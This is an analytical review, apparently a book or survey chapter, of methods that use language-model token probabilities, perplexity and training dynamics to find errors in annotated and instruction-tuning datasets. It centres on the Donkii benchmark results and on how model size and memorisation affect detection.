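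In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for identifying annotation errors. They used 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, the same four read all 1,933 explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who originally chose it rejected their own explanation.

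In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no upper limit, and both later stood by that choice. One chose "follows", but all four rejected the explanation for it in the second round. The fourth chose "contradicts" because the text mentions cents and not dollars, then later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three annotators accepted it. "Contradicts" is therefore an error by the dataset's definition, but it would have been valid if the other annotators' judgments had decided the matter.

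Of the 878 different labels that the items received, 129 turned out to be errors, or 14.7%. After removing them, the items still had 1.5 valid labels on average. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then trained a small language model on all the labels and ranked them by mean probability over training. The average precision was 22.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random ranking. Simply counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label gave 40.8%, and counting how many explanations the other annotators accepted gave 46.5%. (A language model that read the explanations did better than the probabilities but worse than either of these.)

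About 24 of the 100 most suspicious labels in the probability ranking were errors. Another 18 to 30 were the only valid label for their item, so neither error nor disagreement explains why the model gave them low probabilities. The rest, roughly half, were valid but belonged to items with more than one valid label. Such labels probably make up about half of the full list too. The ranking therefore moved errors up somewhat but did little to move reasonable disagreements down.

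The probabilities were more useful when combined with the annotators' choices. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many people had chosen them and used the mean probability only to break ties, average precision rose to 50.4%, higher than for any of the human judgments alone. This method is rarely possible with instruction data because most instructions come with a single response.

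Later work has made the line between error and disagreement look less clear. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models instead of people to write and check the explanations. Only one of its twelve set-ups ranked errors better than the mean probability had. The researchers also trained two models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would divide their votes between the three labels. Removing the labels that annotators had taken back made the predictions worse. For one model, F1, a standard accuracy measure, fell from 0.584 to 0.550, and the distance between predicted and actual votes rose from 0.170 to 0.251. Removing the labels that language models rejected improved F1 in every set-up but usually made the distance worse.

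One possible explanation is that a person can consider their own label a mistake even though many other people would choose it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a measurement instead of simply dividing labels into right and wrong. It uses the two rounds of VariErr to estimate how difficult each item is, separately from lasting differences between annotators.

Responses to instructions can vary far more than a choice among three labels. Two competent people writing a story about the same topic will share almost no sentences. A model will therefore assign low probabilities to the words of each story, even if it could easily write one just as good.

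### Errors that a model finds probable

Errors can also look sound. They are harder to notice than sound examples that look suspicious, because nobody inspects the bottom of the list. The T0 template whose responses are all empty is an extreme case, and the sports teams in CoNLL-2003 are a milder one.

Klie and colleagues distinguish incorrect labels from inconsistent ones. A label is incorrect if there is one true label and the dataset has another, as when the city of Durban is labelled a person. It is inconsistent if several labels would be defensible but similar cases are labelled differently. In one CoNLL-2003 article, "Wimbledon" is labelled a location in the text and "miscellaneous" in the headline.

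They counted how many of 16 detection methods caught each of the 293 known errors in their version of the dataset. At least half of the methods caught each of the 50 errors they called easy. Between a quarter and a half caught each of another 78, and fewer than a quarter caught each of the remaining 165, the hard cases. Inconsistencies made up half of the easy cases and about three quarters of the hard ones.

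The methods failed in different cases. The next table compares three of them when each flags the 10% of items it ranks as most suspicious. Label entropy measures how mixed a word's labels are across the dataset. The nearest-neighbour method measures how mixed the labels are among words that a language model represents as similar in context.

| Share caught | Confidence | Label entropy | Nearest neighbours |
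|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, incorrect | 66% | 29% | 40% |
| Easy, inconsistent | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| Medium, incorrect | 31% | 0% | 22% |
| Medium, inconsistent | 23% | 63% | 44% |
| Hard, incorrect | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Hard, inconsistent | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Confidence did better on plain mistakes, but on inconsistencies of medium difficulty it caught only about a third as many as label entropy. Comparing the labels of the same word can reveal even a common inconsistency, as long as the correct label is more frequent. None of the three methods caught many of the hard inconsistencies.

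The easy and hard groups call for some caution because they depend on which methods Klie and colleagues tested. Most of the 16 methods rely on a trained model's predictions, so errors to which such models assign high probability were bound to end up in the hard group.

Instruction data contains another kind of error that a model can assign high probability to, a false statement in fluent and typical language. The tweet about the 63 bears is an example. It is worded like a typical tweet about an animal rescue, and without the article, nothing in the pair contradicts it. The number 63 may be improbable, but so is almost any specific number, including a correct one. In another Alpaca pair, the input mentions a dataset of 500 people with the variable "income" but doesn't include it, and the response gives the mean income as $50,000. A round figure like that is probably one of the more likely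 guesses.

This problem is worse in Alpaca because a language model wrote the responses, so its errors are text that a model gave enough probability to generate. Another model that learned from similar text may well assign many of these errors similar probabilities. When a person mistypes an answer or clicks on the wrong label, the error doesn't depend on a model's probabilities, so it should be easier to find.

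### Improbable examples as the ones to keep

Researchers who select training data use nearly the same quantities as error detection, but often draw the opposite conclusion from them. Their aim is to train on a small part of a dataset and get a model as good as one trained on all of it, or better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, proposed a widely used score for this called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. It divides the mean loss per token of a response given its instruction by the mean loss of the same response without the instruction:

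$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\mathcal{L}(y)}$$

The numerator of IFD is the logarithm of the perplexity. The denominator corrects for responses that are improbable under any instruction, for example because they contain rare names. A low IFD means the instruction made the response much easier to predict, while a value near 1 means it hardly helped.

Li and colleagues first trained a model briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions, then used it to score the whole dataset. They discarded pairs with an IFD above 1, assuming that the response didn't belong to the instruction, and kept the pairs with the highest remaining scores. They then trained a model on the 5% of Alpaca selected this way. Three human judges compared its answers with those of the original Alpaca model on 100 instructions, and preferred the new model on 49 and the original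 on 26, with 25 ties. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the new model scored 36.5, compared with 41.7 for the original.

Li and colleagues' comparison with plain loss is the most relevant part for error detection. They trained a model on the pairs with the highest loss given the instruction, which are the most suspicious pairs by single-epoch perplexity, and it performed significantly worse than the original Alpaca model. This seems to contradict what Swayamdipta and colleagues found about low-confidence examples. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the missing denominator, since a high loss can come from the response text alone.

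The size of the selection may matter too. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 pairs has 500 errors, and a ranking places 400 of them among the 1,000 most suspicious pairs and 450 among the 3,333 most suspicious. Errors then make up 40% of the top tenth but less than 14% of the top third. Swayamdipta and colleagues kept a third of datasets with fairly clean labels, while Li and colleagues kept at most 20% of a dataset known for its errors. A smaller selection from the top of such a list depends more on clean data.

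IFD doesn't remove this problem, because an error can raise the score without pushing it over 1. One Donkii item asks for a "Yes" or "No" on whether two sentences about stock indices are paraphrases. They aren't, but the response is "Yes". Suppose the instruction raises a model's probability for "Yes" from 0.001 to 0.2. The IFD is $\ln 0.2 / \ln 0.001 = 0.23$. If the instruction raises the probability of "No" from 0.001 to 0.8, the correct response has an IFD of 0.03. Both scores are far below 1, since the question makes either word much more likely. The filter therefore keeps both versions, and the wrong one looks like the harder and more valuable example.

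The cut-off at 1 is better suited to catching responses that belong to some other instruction. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) applies it to pairs for training models to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and discards every pair with an IFD of 1 or more before any further selection. The threshold needs no tuning, but a response with a single wrong number, like Alpaca's mean of 6.4, would easily pass because the instruction still helps a model predict nearly all of its words.

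IFD also depends heavily on the type of task. The most common requests among the top 5% of Alpaca pairs were to write or generate a story, while those among the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence, where much of the response copies the input. Li and colleagues suggest that the creative tasks are more useful because they require a model to draw on its existing knowledge. *T-SHIRT* (2025) similarly assumes that harder examples are more informative, but refines the score by counting only some tokens.

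*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) also treats perplexity and IFD as measures of difficulty, but it defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities rather than losses, which can change the ranking. For example, suppose one response has a loss of 0.5 given the instruction and 1.0 without it, and another has losses of 2.4 and 4.0. The ratios of losses are 0.50 and 0.60, so the second response ranks as harder. The ratios of perplexities are $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ and $e^{-1.6} = 0.20$, so the first ranks as harder. The two definitions agree only on which pairs score above 1.

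### Probable responses as the ones to keep

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, made the opposite choice. Their method, GRAPE, takes several responses to each instruction and keeps the one most probable under the model they are about to train. The idea is that a model learns better from responses close to what it would already write, because training then disturbs less of what it learned from ordinary text.

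They tested this on about 350,000 instructions from two public training collections, each with at least two responses. The table shows average scores over a range of benchmarks for three models. (The paper's own table labels the lowest-probability row "Highest", evidently by mistake.)

| Response kept for each instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 35.9 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
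| Random | 32.8 | 28.1 | 46.1 |
| Least probable | 30.8 | 25.5 | 42.6 |

This result provides little evidence about errors, though it seems to support distrusting improbable responses, because Zhang and colleagues assume that all the candidates are already good. In an earlier experiment on mathematics and coding, they filtered newly generated responses by whether the answers were valid. In this experiment, the candidates came from established training sets or were the preferred responses in comparisons. A low probability here could reflect little more than an unfamiliar style or a different way of solving the problem.

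Familiarity also helps only up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions written by an already trained version of the same model, its average score was 29.4, compared with 36.8 when it was trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the solutions.

GRAPE and IFD can both work because they compare different things. IFD compares pairs with different instructions, so a high score can reflect a demanding task. GRAPE compares responses to the same instruction, so only the responses differ. Error detection on an ordinary instruction dataset has to compare pairs with different instructions, because there is usually just one response per instruction. A sound but unusual story is then ranked against a wrong one-word answer, and their order depends on how the score combines token probabilities.

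## How the four scores did on three instruction datasets

Donkii contains three public instruction datasets in which a small share of the examples are marked as flawed or clean. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used these marks to compare average probability, perplexity, minimum probability and the area under the margin. They obtained the marks differently for each dataset, which affects how informative the results are.

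### How each dataset got its marked errors

| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Flawed | Clean | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Pool of Prompts (P3) | The researchers inserted them | 12,237 | 12,237 | 399,472 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Contributors made them and later corrected them | 585 | 1,088 | 101,783 |
| Alpaca | A language model made them | 146 | 173 | 48,425 |

P3 is the collection with the faulty template that caused T0 to learn to answer with an empty string. Each P3 task combines one older dataset with one template, and the Donkii version has 417 tasks. Marking all of P3 by hand was not feasible, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the tasks by perplexity and read the most suspicious examples in the top 20. They found empty responses, responses with severe spelling or factual errors, and prompts cut short by preprocessing, which sometimes removed the passage a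 question was about.

They repaired or removed what they had found and then put similar errors back in, so that they knew where every one of them was. For each of these four changes they picked five tasks at random:

- Replace every response with an empty string.
- Replace about half of the responses with text generated by Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta.
- Cut about half of the prompts to half their length.
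- Replace about half of the responses with the response to a different example.

The last change is standard in error-detection research. If a task has only a few possible answers, such a swap can leave the response correct by accident, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't describe a check for this.

Super-Natural Instructions is another collection of converted datasets, with 1,616 tasks. Its contributors reviewed each other's work on GitHub, so anyone can compare the first version of a task with the corrected one. At least one response had changed in 455 of the 1,613 tasks that Weber-Genzel and colleagues could download. Two of the researchers and a master's student compared the versions without knowing which was newer. They accepted a task as flawed only if all three agreed that at least 90% of its changed examples contained an error, which left 17 tasks. They took up to 64 changed examples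 from the old version of each of these tasks as flawed and 64 examples from the new version as clean.

These errors are real but aren't typical slips. The 585 flawed examples come from 17 tasks, about 34 per task, and the errors within a task probably tend to have the same cause. A task with one wrong answer among hundreds of good corrections would not have met the 90% condition.

Alpaca's labels come from the 300 comparisons with the volunteer-corrected version, whose pairs were matched by a search based on shared words. When all three annotators preferred the same example in a pair, it was labeled clean and the other was labeled flawed. This should produce equal numbers of each, but there are 146 flawed examples and 173 clean ones, and it isn't clear why. Of the three datasets, Alpaca is the closest to what a reviewer of free-form answers would face, because its errors are natural, varied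 and scattered over many instructions. It is also by far the smallest test.

### Training and evaluation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used four sizes of Google's T5, a model family from around 2020, in a version further trained as ordinary language models. The sizes ranged from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained a separate model on each dataset for ten epochs, using the flawed, clean and unmarked examples together, and calculated the four scores from the token probabilities at each epoch. They computed average precision on only the marked examples. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but the reported spread for the 3-billion-parameter model is exactly 0.0 for every score on P3 and Alpaca, which suggests they ran it only once on those datasets.

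Leaving out the unmarked examples was necessary because nobody knows which are flawed, but it makes the absolute figures much higher than a reviewer should expect. Suppose the top part of a ranking contains half of all flawed examples and a tenth of all sound ones. If half of the examples are flawed, as in the marked part of P3, 83% of that top part consists of errors. If only 3% are flawed, the figure is 13%. Comparisons between scores are less affected, though a score that is especially good at the very top of the list would do relatively better when errors are rare.

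The models also trained on both the flawed examples and their corrected versions. In an affected P3 task, about half of the training examples are flawed and the other half are originals. The usual argument for these scores assumes that errors are rare and conflict with the rest of the data, which is far from the case here. But the model has always seen correct responses for the same task, and these may not exist in a real dataset. P3-Donkii therefore doesn't reproduce the T0 failure, where the model had no originals to learn from. A good result on the inserted empty responses doesn't mean that the ranking would have caught the real ones.

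### Results for the base-sized model

Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the base-sized model, which has 220 million parameters. The table gives its average precision in percent, averaged over the seeds.

| Dataset | Chance | Average probability | Perplexity | Minimum probability | Area under the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 50.0 | **81.7** | 76.1 | 51.2 | 53.6 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.2 | **42.4** | 31.8 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
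| Alpaca | 46.7 | 51.9 | **53.7** | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Mean | 44.0 | **58.7** | 53.9 | 44.1 | 44.9 |

The chance levels here are the exact expected values for a random order, calculated with Bestgen's procedure. The published levels for the two smaller datasets are slightly lower, at 34.9 and 45.1, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the share of errors as an estimate, which is too low for a set as small as Alpaca's 319 marked examples. The published value for Alpaca also seems to contain a small error in the calculation, since 146 out of 319 is 45.8%. Using the exact values makes only a small difference, but it matters for Alpaca because the scores there are only a few points above chance.

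Average probability had the highest mean across the three datasets because of its results on P3 and Super-Natural Instructions. On the latter, it was the only score above chance. The other three were 3 to 5 points below chance, so they tended to rank clean examples as more suspicious than flawed ones. On Alpaca, perplexity did best, but all four scores were within 3 points of each other.

Minimum probability and the margin did barely better than a random order overall, with means of 44.1% and 44.9% against 44.0%. The P3 results are the most striking. Average probability reached 81.7% there, so the token probabilities contained information about the inserted errors. Minimum probability and the margin use probabilities from the same models but reached only 51.2% and 53.6%, so the way they combine the tokens loses nearly all of that information.

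### Twelve combinations of dataset and model size

Three datasets and four model sizes give twelve combinations on which to compare the scores. The next table shows how often each score was the best of the four and how often it beat the exact chance level.

| Score | Mean average precision | Best of the four | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 56.5 | 8, plus one tie | 11 of 12 |
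| Perplexity | 52.0 | 3, plus one tie | 8 of 12 |
| Minimum probability | 44.6 | 0 | 7 of 12 |
| Area under the margin | 43.5 | 0 | 7 of 12 |

The pattern seen with the base-sized model therefore held at other sizes. On Super-Natural Instructions, perplexity, minimum probability and the margin were below chance at every size, while average probability was above chance at every size except the smallest. Minimum probability and the margin beat chance in most of the twelve combinations, but mostly by a small amount, and their means were again within a percentage point of the 44.0% that a random order would score.

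Average probability also had the highest result on each dataset, with 84.3% on P3, 48.1% on Super-Natural Instructions and 55.4% on Alpaca. These are 34, 13 and 9 points above chance. They are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of sixteen combinations of score and model size, chosen after seeing the results, which isn't possible for someone with a new dataset and no marked errors.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that average probability is clearly the best of the four. This seems right as a summary of the whole benchmark, but the count of eight wins to three makes the evidence look broader than it is. The twelve combinations aren't independent, since models of different sizes ranked the same examples. There are really three datasets, and perplexity compares quite differently with average probability on each:

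- **P3.** Average probability won at every size, by 5 to 11 points.
- **Super-Natural Instructions.** Average probability won at the three larger sizes, by 6 to 15 points. Perplexity won at the smallest size by 0.4 points, but both scores were below chance there, so this win has no practical value.
- **Alpaca.** Average probability won by 0.9 points at the smallest size. Perplexity won at the next two, by 1.8 and 3.3 points, and the two tied at 53.1% for the largest model.

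The clear wins for average probability are all on the two datasets with very short responses. On Alpaca, where responses are much longer, perplexity is slightly ahead on average over the four sizes, at 53.4% against 52.3%.

The Alpaca differences are also small compared with the noise. In a random order of $N$ examples with a share $p$ of errors, average precision has a standard deviation of roughly

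$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For the 319 marked Alpaca examples this is about 2.8 points. The best result, 55.4%, is about three standard deviations above chance, and the results for perplexity are between two and three, so both scores probably carry some information about Alpaca's errors. But a lead of one to three points between two scores could easily disappear with a different 319 examples. The spread between seeds, at most 1.2 points on Alpaca, doesn't measure this uncertainty, because it reflects only the randomness of training. Donkii therefore gives little reason to choose one of average probability and perplexity over the other for cleaning a dataset of long answers.

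For Super-Natural Instructions, the same formula gives 1.2 points, which is probably much too low. The formula treats the 1,673 marked examples as independent, but they come from only 17 tasks. If a score happens to work well on two or three large tasks, its result can rise by several points.

### Results by kind of error

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also measured how well average probability found each kind of error, using the model size that had done best on each dataset. The chance levels in the table are again exact values. Calculating them requires the number of clean examples in each group, which can be inferred from the published chance levels.

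| Dataset | Kind of error | Flawed examples | Chance | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | Incorrect output | 9,777 | 50.0 | 89.4 |
| P3 | Underspecified input | 2,460 | 50.1 | 68.0 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Incorrect output | 516 | 38.6 | 51.7 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Formatting | 64 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Wrong modality | 3 | 5.6 | 14.9 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Noise | 2 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
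| Alpaca | Noise | 77 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca | Wrong modality | 29 | 54.1 | 61.5 |
| Alpaca | Factual or arithmetical error | 14 | 35.0 | 55.7 |
| Alpaca | Incorrect output | 13 | 43.0 | 62.6 |
| Alpaca | Underspecified input | 13 | 53.9 | 72.2 |

The two P3 rows are the only ones with many examples, and their results fit how the scores work. In the first, the response is wrong because it is empty, comes from another example or is Llama-7B's attempt. In the second, the response is the original one, but the prompt has been shortened. A score can detect this only if the missing text would have made the response more probable. It often would have, as when the missing half of a passage contained the answer to a question, but presumably not always. The result is still 18 points above chance, so average probability can also detect some errors in the prompt.

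On Alpaca, average probability did no better than chance at detecting noise, which accounts for more than half of the marked errors. This fits examples like the essay on public transport, whose input contains stray text. All of the gain on this dataset therefore comes from the other 69 errors. A text search for phrases like "no input" would probably find many of the noisy examples.

The results for those 69 errors are encouraging but rest on very few examples. Factual and arithmetical errors, such as the wrong mean of 6.4, scored 55.7% against a chance level of 35.0%. With 14 flawed examples and about 33 clean ones, scores from random ordering have a standard deviation of around 7 points, so the difference is probably real. Underspecified inputs scored 18 points above chance, but with a standard deviation of around 10. Wrong-modality errors scored only about one standard deviation above chance,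 which could be luck.

The scores on Super-Natural Instructions are even less informative than their size suggests, because some rows appear to cover only one or two tasks. Each flawed task contributed at most 64 flawed examples and exactly 64 clean ones, so the number of tasks in each row can be calculated from the published chance levels. Incorrect output covers about 13 tasks. The 64 formatting errors are consistent with one task, the two noisy examples are also consistent with one, and the three modality errors seem to come from two. The 51.9% for formatting errors therefore describes performance on a single template. With only two noisy examples among 66, ranking them 3rd and 7th would be enough to score 31%.

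Some other combination of score and model size did much better on the two kinds of error that average probability missed. The best result was 18.1 points above the published chance level for Alpaca's noise and 13.7 points above it for formatting errors. With corrected chance levels, the leads are about 17 and 12 points. The lead for noise is around four standard deviations, so picking the best of sixteen results probably doesn't explain it. Noisy examples therefore do seem to differ somewhat in their token probabilities. But Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't name the combination that detected the noise, and a reviewer who didn't already know what the errors looked like couldn't have chosen it.

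### Using only the last epoch

All of these scores are averages over ten epochs. To find out how much the averaging helps, Weber-Genzel and colleagues also calculated the scores from the last epoch alone. The average precision of the best combination of score and model size dropped by 1.3 points on P3, 3.9 on Super-Natural Instructions and 1.2 on Alpaca.

These losses could have been larger, because a model can memorise wrong responses by the end of training. On P3, the best result would have fallen from 34 to about 33 points above chance, so the models evidently hadn't memorised most of the inserted errors even after seeing them ten times. The drop on Super-Natural Instructions matters more, because it removes almost a third of the 13-point lead over chance.

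Averaging scores across epochs is worthwhile if you are training the model anyway, but you can get a ranking nearly as good from the finished model alone. The comparison doesn't cover models that never trained on the data, because even the last-epoch scores came from models that had trained on every example ten times.

### Ranking whole tasks

A faulty template usually spoils many examples at once, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried to find flawed tasks, not just flawed examples, in Super-Natural Instructions. They ranked the tasks by the mean or median of their examples' scores. The median worked better on average, perhaps because a few very improbable examples can't change it much. Perplexity also moved ahead of average probability. The best result was 69.3%, compared with 48.1% for single examples.

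The two percentages can't be compared, despite the large apparent improvement, because the paper gives no chance level for the 69.3%. The chance level depends on which tasks were ranked. Weber-Genzel and colleagues write that they followed the same procedure as for single examples, which excludes everything unmarked. The ranking would then contain only the old and new versions of the 17 flawed tasks. A random order of these 34 tasks, half of them flawed, has an expected average precision of 54.7%. If they instead ranked the 17 flawed tasks among all 1,613, a random order would score only about 1.5%.

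| Ranking | Chance | Best result | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | 35.2 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Tasks, 17 flawed and 17 clean | 54.7 | 69.3 | 14.6 |
| Tasks, 17 flawed among 1,613 | 1.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 |

In the last case, ranking tasks would work very well, putting most of the flawed ones near the top of a long list. With 34 tasks, which fits the description better, the lead over chance is hardly bigger than for single examples. With so few tasks, a random order also has a standard deviation of around 9 points, so a lead of 14.6 isn't conclusive. The switch from average probability to perplexity is equally uncertain, because moving one or two tasks up or down the list could reverse it.

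Ranking tasks is still practical when a dataset has them. A reviewer can judge a template from a few examples, and correcting the template fixes every example made from it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found the original faults in P3 this way, by ranking its tasks by perplexity and reading examples from only 20 of them. This shows that the method can find errors nobody had planted, but not whether it beats random selection, since nobody read 20 random tasks for comparison. Alpaca's examples aren't grouped into tasks, so the approach can't be used there.

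### Inserted errors and older models

Using perplexity to look for P3's errors could have biased the test. An error to which a model assigns high probability was unlikely to appear among the top 20 tasks, so the error types that the researchers later inserted probably lean towards ones that probability can detect. Weber-Genzel and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the effect minimal because they found similar kinds of error in Super-Natural Instructions by hand. The bias can't explain why average probability beat perplexity, since if anything it should have favoured perplexity. But it may well explain part of the gap between P3, where the best result was 34 points above chance, and the two datasets with natural errors, where it was 13 and 9 points above.

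Most of that gap probably comes from the errors being artificial. Weber-Genzel and colleagues note that inserted errors are generally easier to find than natural ones, as Klie and colleagues had observed for classification. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) suggests a reason. It created realistic mistakes by picking annotators at random and restoring the labels on which they had disagreed with the final version. Such mistakes are correlated with the text. If an annotator misreads a certain kind of sentence, the wrong labels follow a pattern that a model can learn during training. A response swapped in from a random example follows no such pattern, so the rest of the data contradicts it. The P3 results are therefore best read as an upper limit, and the other two datasets give a better idea of what to expect in practice.

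Some separate evidence supports using the mean probability on instruction data. *Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which studies training on data that stays with its separate owners, plotted examples of known quality by the mean and variance of their probability over the epochs. The low-quality examples clustered where both values were low. This agrees with Donkii on the direction of the effect, but the evidence is a plot rather than a ranking scored by average precision, and it doesn't compare the mean with perplexity or the other scores.

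The Donkii figures are also old for this field. Weber-Genzel and colleagues first released them in September 2023, and the largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters. There seems to be no published rerun on current models, though one wouldn't be difficult, because MaiNLP, the Munich research group behind the benchmark, has made all three datasets public. The public P3 file matches the paper, with about 424,000 rows, but the Super-Natural Instructions file has about 67,400 rows instead of 103,456, and the Alpaca file has about 53,600 instead of 48,744. A rerun might therefore not reproduce the original numbers exactly, even with the same T5 models.

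*Hidden Cartographer* (2026) uses the same quantities to choose instruction data under a limited budget. It tracks the probability of each response over a series of training checkpoints. Its score penalizes examples whose mean probability or variability is far from the median, so it avoids both extremes instead of sending the least probable examples to a reviewer. The paper doesn't test whether the examples it avoids are errors.

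*AutoDataBench* (2026) does start from known errors. It adds seven kinds of error, such as wrong arguments or calls that don't match the request, to a dataset for teaching models to call software functions. A language model then filters or repairs the data without seeing which examples are corrupt, and its score depends on how well a small model performs after training on the cleaned set. Nobody has yet ranked this data by token probability. Doing so would give a second test with thousands of marked errors, though they are again artificial.

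## How model size changes what the scores can see

In Donkii, larger language models ranked suspicious responses better on only one of the three datasets, and only up to a point, even though they usually predict text better. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of the average-probability score for the four sizes of T5 that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tuned.

| Parameters | P3 | Super-Natural Instructions | Alpaca | Mean |
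|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | **84.3** | 30.3 | **55.4** | 56.7 |
| 220 million | 81.7 | 42.4 | 51.9 | **58.7** |
| 770 million | 77.4 | **48.1** | 48.9 | 58.1 |
| 3 billion | 66.0 | 38.9 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| Chance, as published | 50.0 | 34.9 | 45.1 | 43.3 |

On P3, whose errors the researchers inserted, the ranking got worse with every increase in model size, and the largest model beat chance by less than half as much as the smallest did. On Super-Natural Instructions, average precision rose from below chance to 48.1% at 770 million parameters, then fell by 9 points. Results on Alpaca show no clear trend, and with only 319 marked examples, differences of a few points could be noise.

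Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommend starting with the 220-million-parameter base model for efficiency. Its mean is only 0.6 points above that of the next size up, which is too little to matter. A better reason to choose it is that it is never more than 5.7 points below the best size on any dataset. The 770-million model trails the best size by up to 6.9 points, the smallest model by up to 17.8 and the largest by up to 18.3.

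The low mean of the 3-billion-parameter model comes mostly from P3. On the two datasets with natural errors, the means from the smallest model to the largest are 42.9, 47.2, 48.5 and 46.0, so the three larger models are within 2.5 points of each other. Most of the evidence that a large model is a poor scorer therefore comes from artificial errors.

### Better models usually find more errors

Research on classification data suggests the opposite. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning compared 13 models on tweets with a part-of-speech label for every word, where 5% of the labels are realistic human mistakes. They tuned each model 25 times with different settings, kept the three best runs, and ranked the labels by loss, which is equivalent to ranking them by the probability of the assigned label.

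Models with a lower loss on the labelling task also found errors with higher precision. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line accounted for 94% of the variation ($r^2$ = 0.94). Scores on GLUE, a general test of language understanding, predicted detection less well ($r^2$ = 0.79). Detection also improved with model size, but Chong and colleagues used the base-sized DeBERTa-v3-base for their other experiments as a compromise between performance and training speed.

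Klie and colleagues asked the same question about model quality in general, using models that ranged from simple taggers to transformers. They calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which is, ignoring ties, the share of model pairs in which the better model also detects errors better, minus the share in which it detects them worse. For ranking by the probability of the assigned label, $\tau$ was 0.49 on text classification and 0.71 on labels for single tokens, both statistically significant, but 0.02 on spans (phrases such as names). For flagging every item whose label differs from the model's prediction, the three values were 0.57, 0.86 and −0.17.

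In the span results, five of the six methods had a negative $\tau$, but none of these overall values was significant and the test had little statistical power, so the results don't show that better models are worse at detection. They are still consistent with an older conjecture by Reiss and colleagues, who deliberately used simple models to clean CoNLL-2003. They suspected that a very good model would also learn to predict the mistakes in the labels. Klie and colleagues found some support for this. When they flagged every disagreement between prediction and label, the model with the lowest recall on the task often caught the most errors, though it also flagged many more correct labels.

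### Scoring examples the model has trained on

The most likely reason for the conflict with Donkii is that its scores are in-sample, meaning that each model had trained on every example it scored. Chong and colleagues scored out-of-sample, tuning a model on one part of the data and ranking another part. Klie and colleagues also scored out-of-sample, using cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, scored the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored everything.

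The two kinds of score differ by exactly the amount that training on an example raises its own probability:

$$p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) + \mathrm{mem}(x, y)$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ comes from a model trained on the whole dataset and $p_{\text{out}}$ from a model trained on everything except this one example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives $p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}$ as the standard definition of memorisation. A wrong response tends to have a low $p_{\text{out}}$, and its memorisation can be large because its probability has more room to rise. In-sample ranking works only if this memorisation doesn't cancel the effect of the low $p_{\text{out}}$.

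A larger model can change both terms. The table shows invented mean token probabilities for one sound and one wrong response.

| Model and scoring | Sound response | Wrong response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, out-of-sample | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Small, in-sample | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Large, out-of-sample | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Large, in-sample | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

In this example the large model is better at telling the two responses apart before it has trained on them, and much worse afterwards. If real models behave this way, both Chong and colleagues' results and the decline on P3 make sense. The rise and fall on Super-Natural Instructions would fit too, if memorisation began to outweigh better predictions above 770 million parameters.

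Klie and colleagues measured how much in-sample scoring can weaken error detection. They trained one model on all the data, scored the same data with it, and compared the results with cross-validation. The share of errors in the most suspicious 10% of the ranking fell by 62 percentage points on the IMDb film reviews, 40 on SST (another sentiment dataset), and 24 on CoNLL-2003. On two other datasets it fell by a point or less.

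Those scores came from a finished model. Donkii averages its scores over ten epochs, so they include probabilities from before the model has had much chance to memorise anything. The loss is therefore probably smaller than in Klie and colleagues' test. They recommend confidence, the average over epochs, when training ten models would take too long.

No published experiment isolates memorisation as the reason the largest model did badly in Donkii. The explanation is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, including task, models and kind of error.

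### Evidence on memorisation since 2025

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong sum. After about 200 epochs, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the wrongly labelled sums, even though it had seen only wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers about 50 epochs later, and by the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them.

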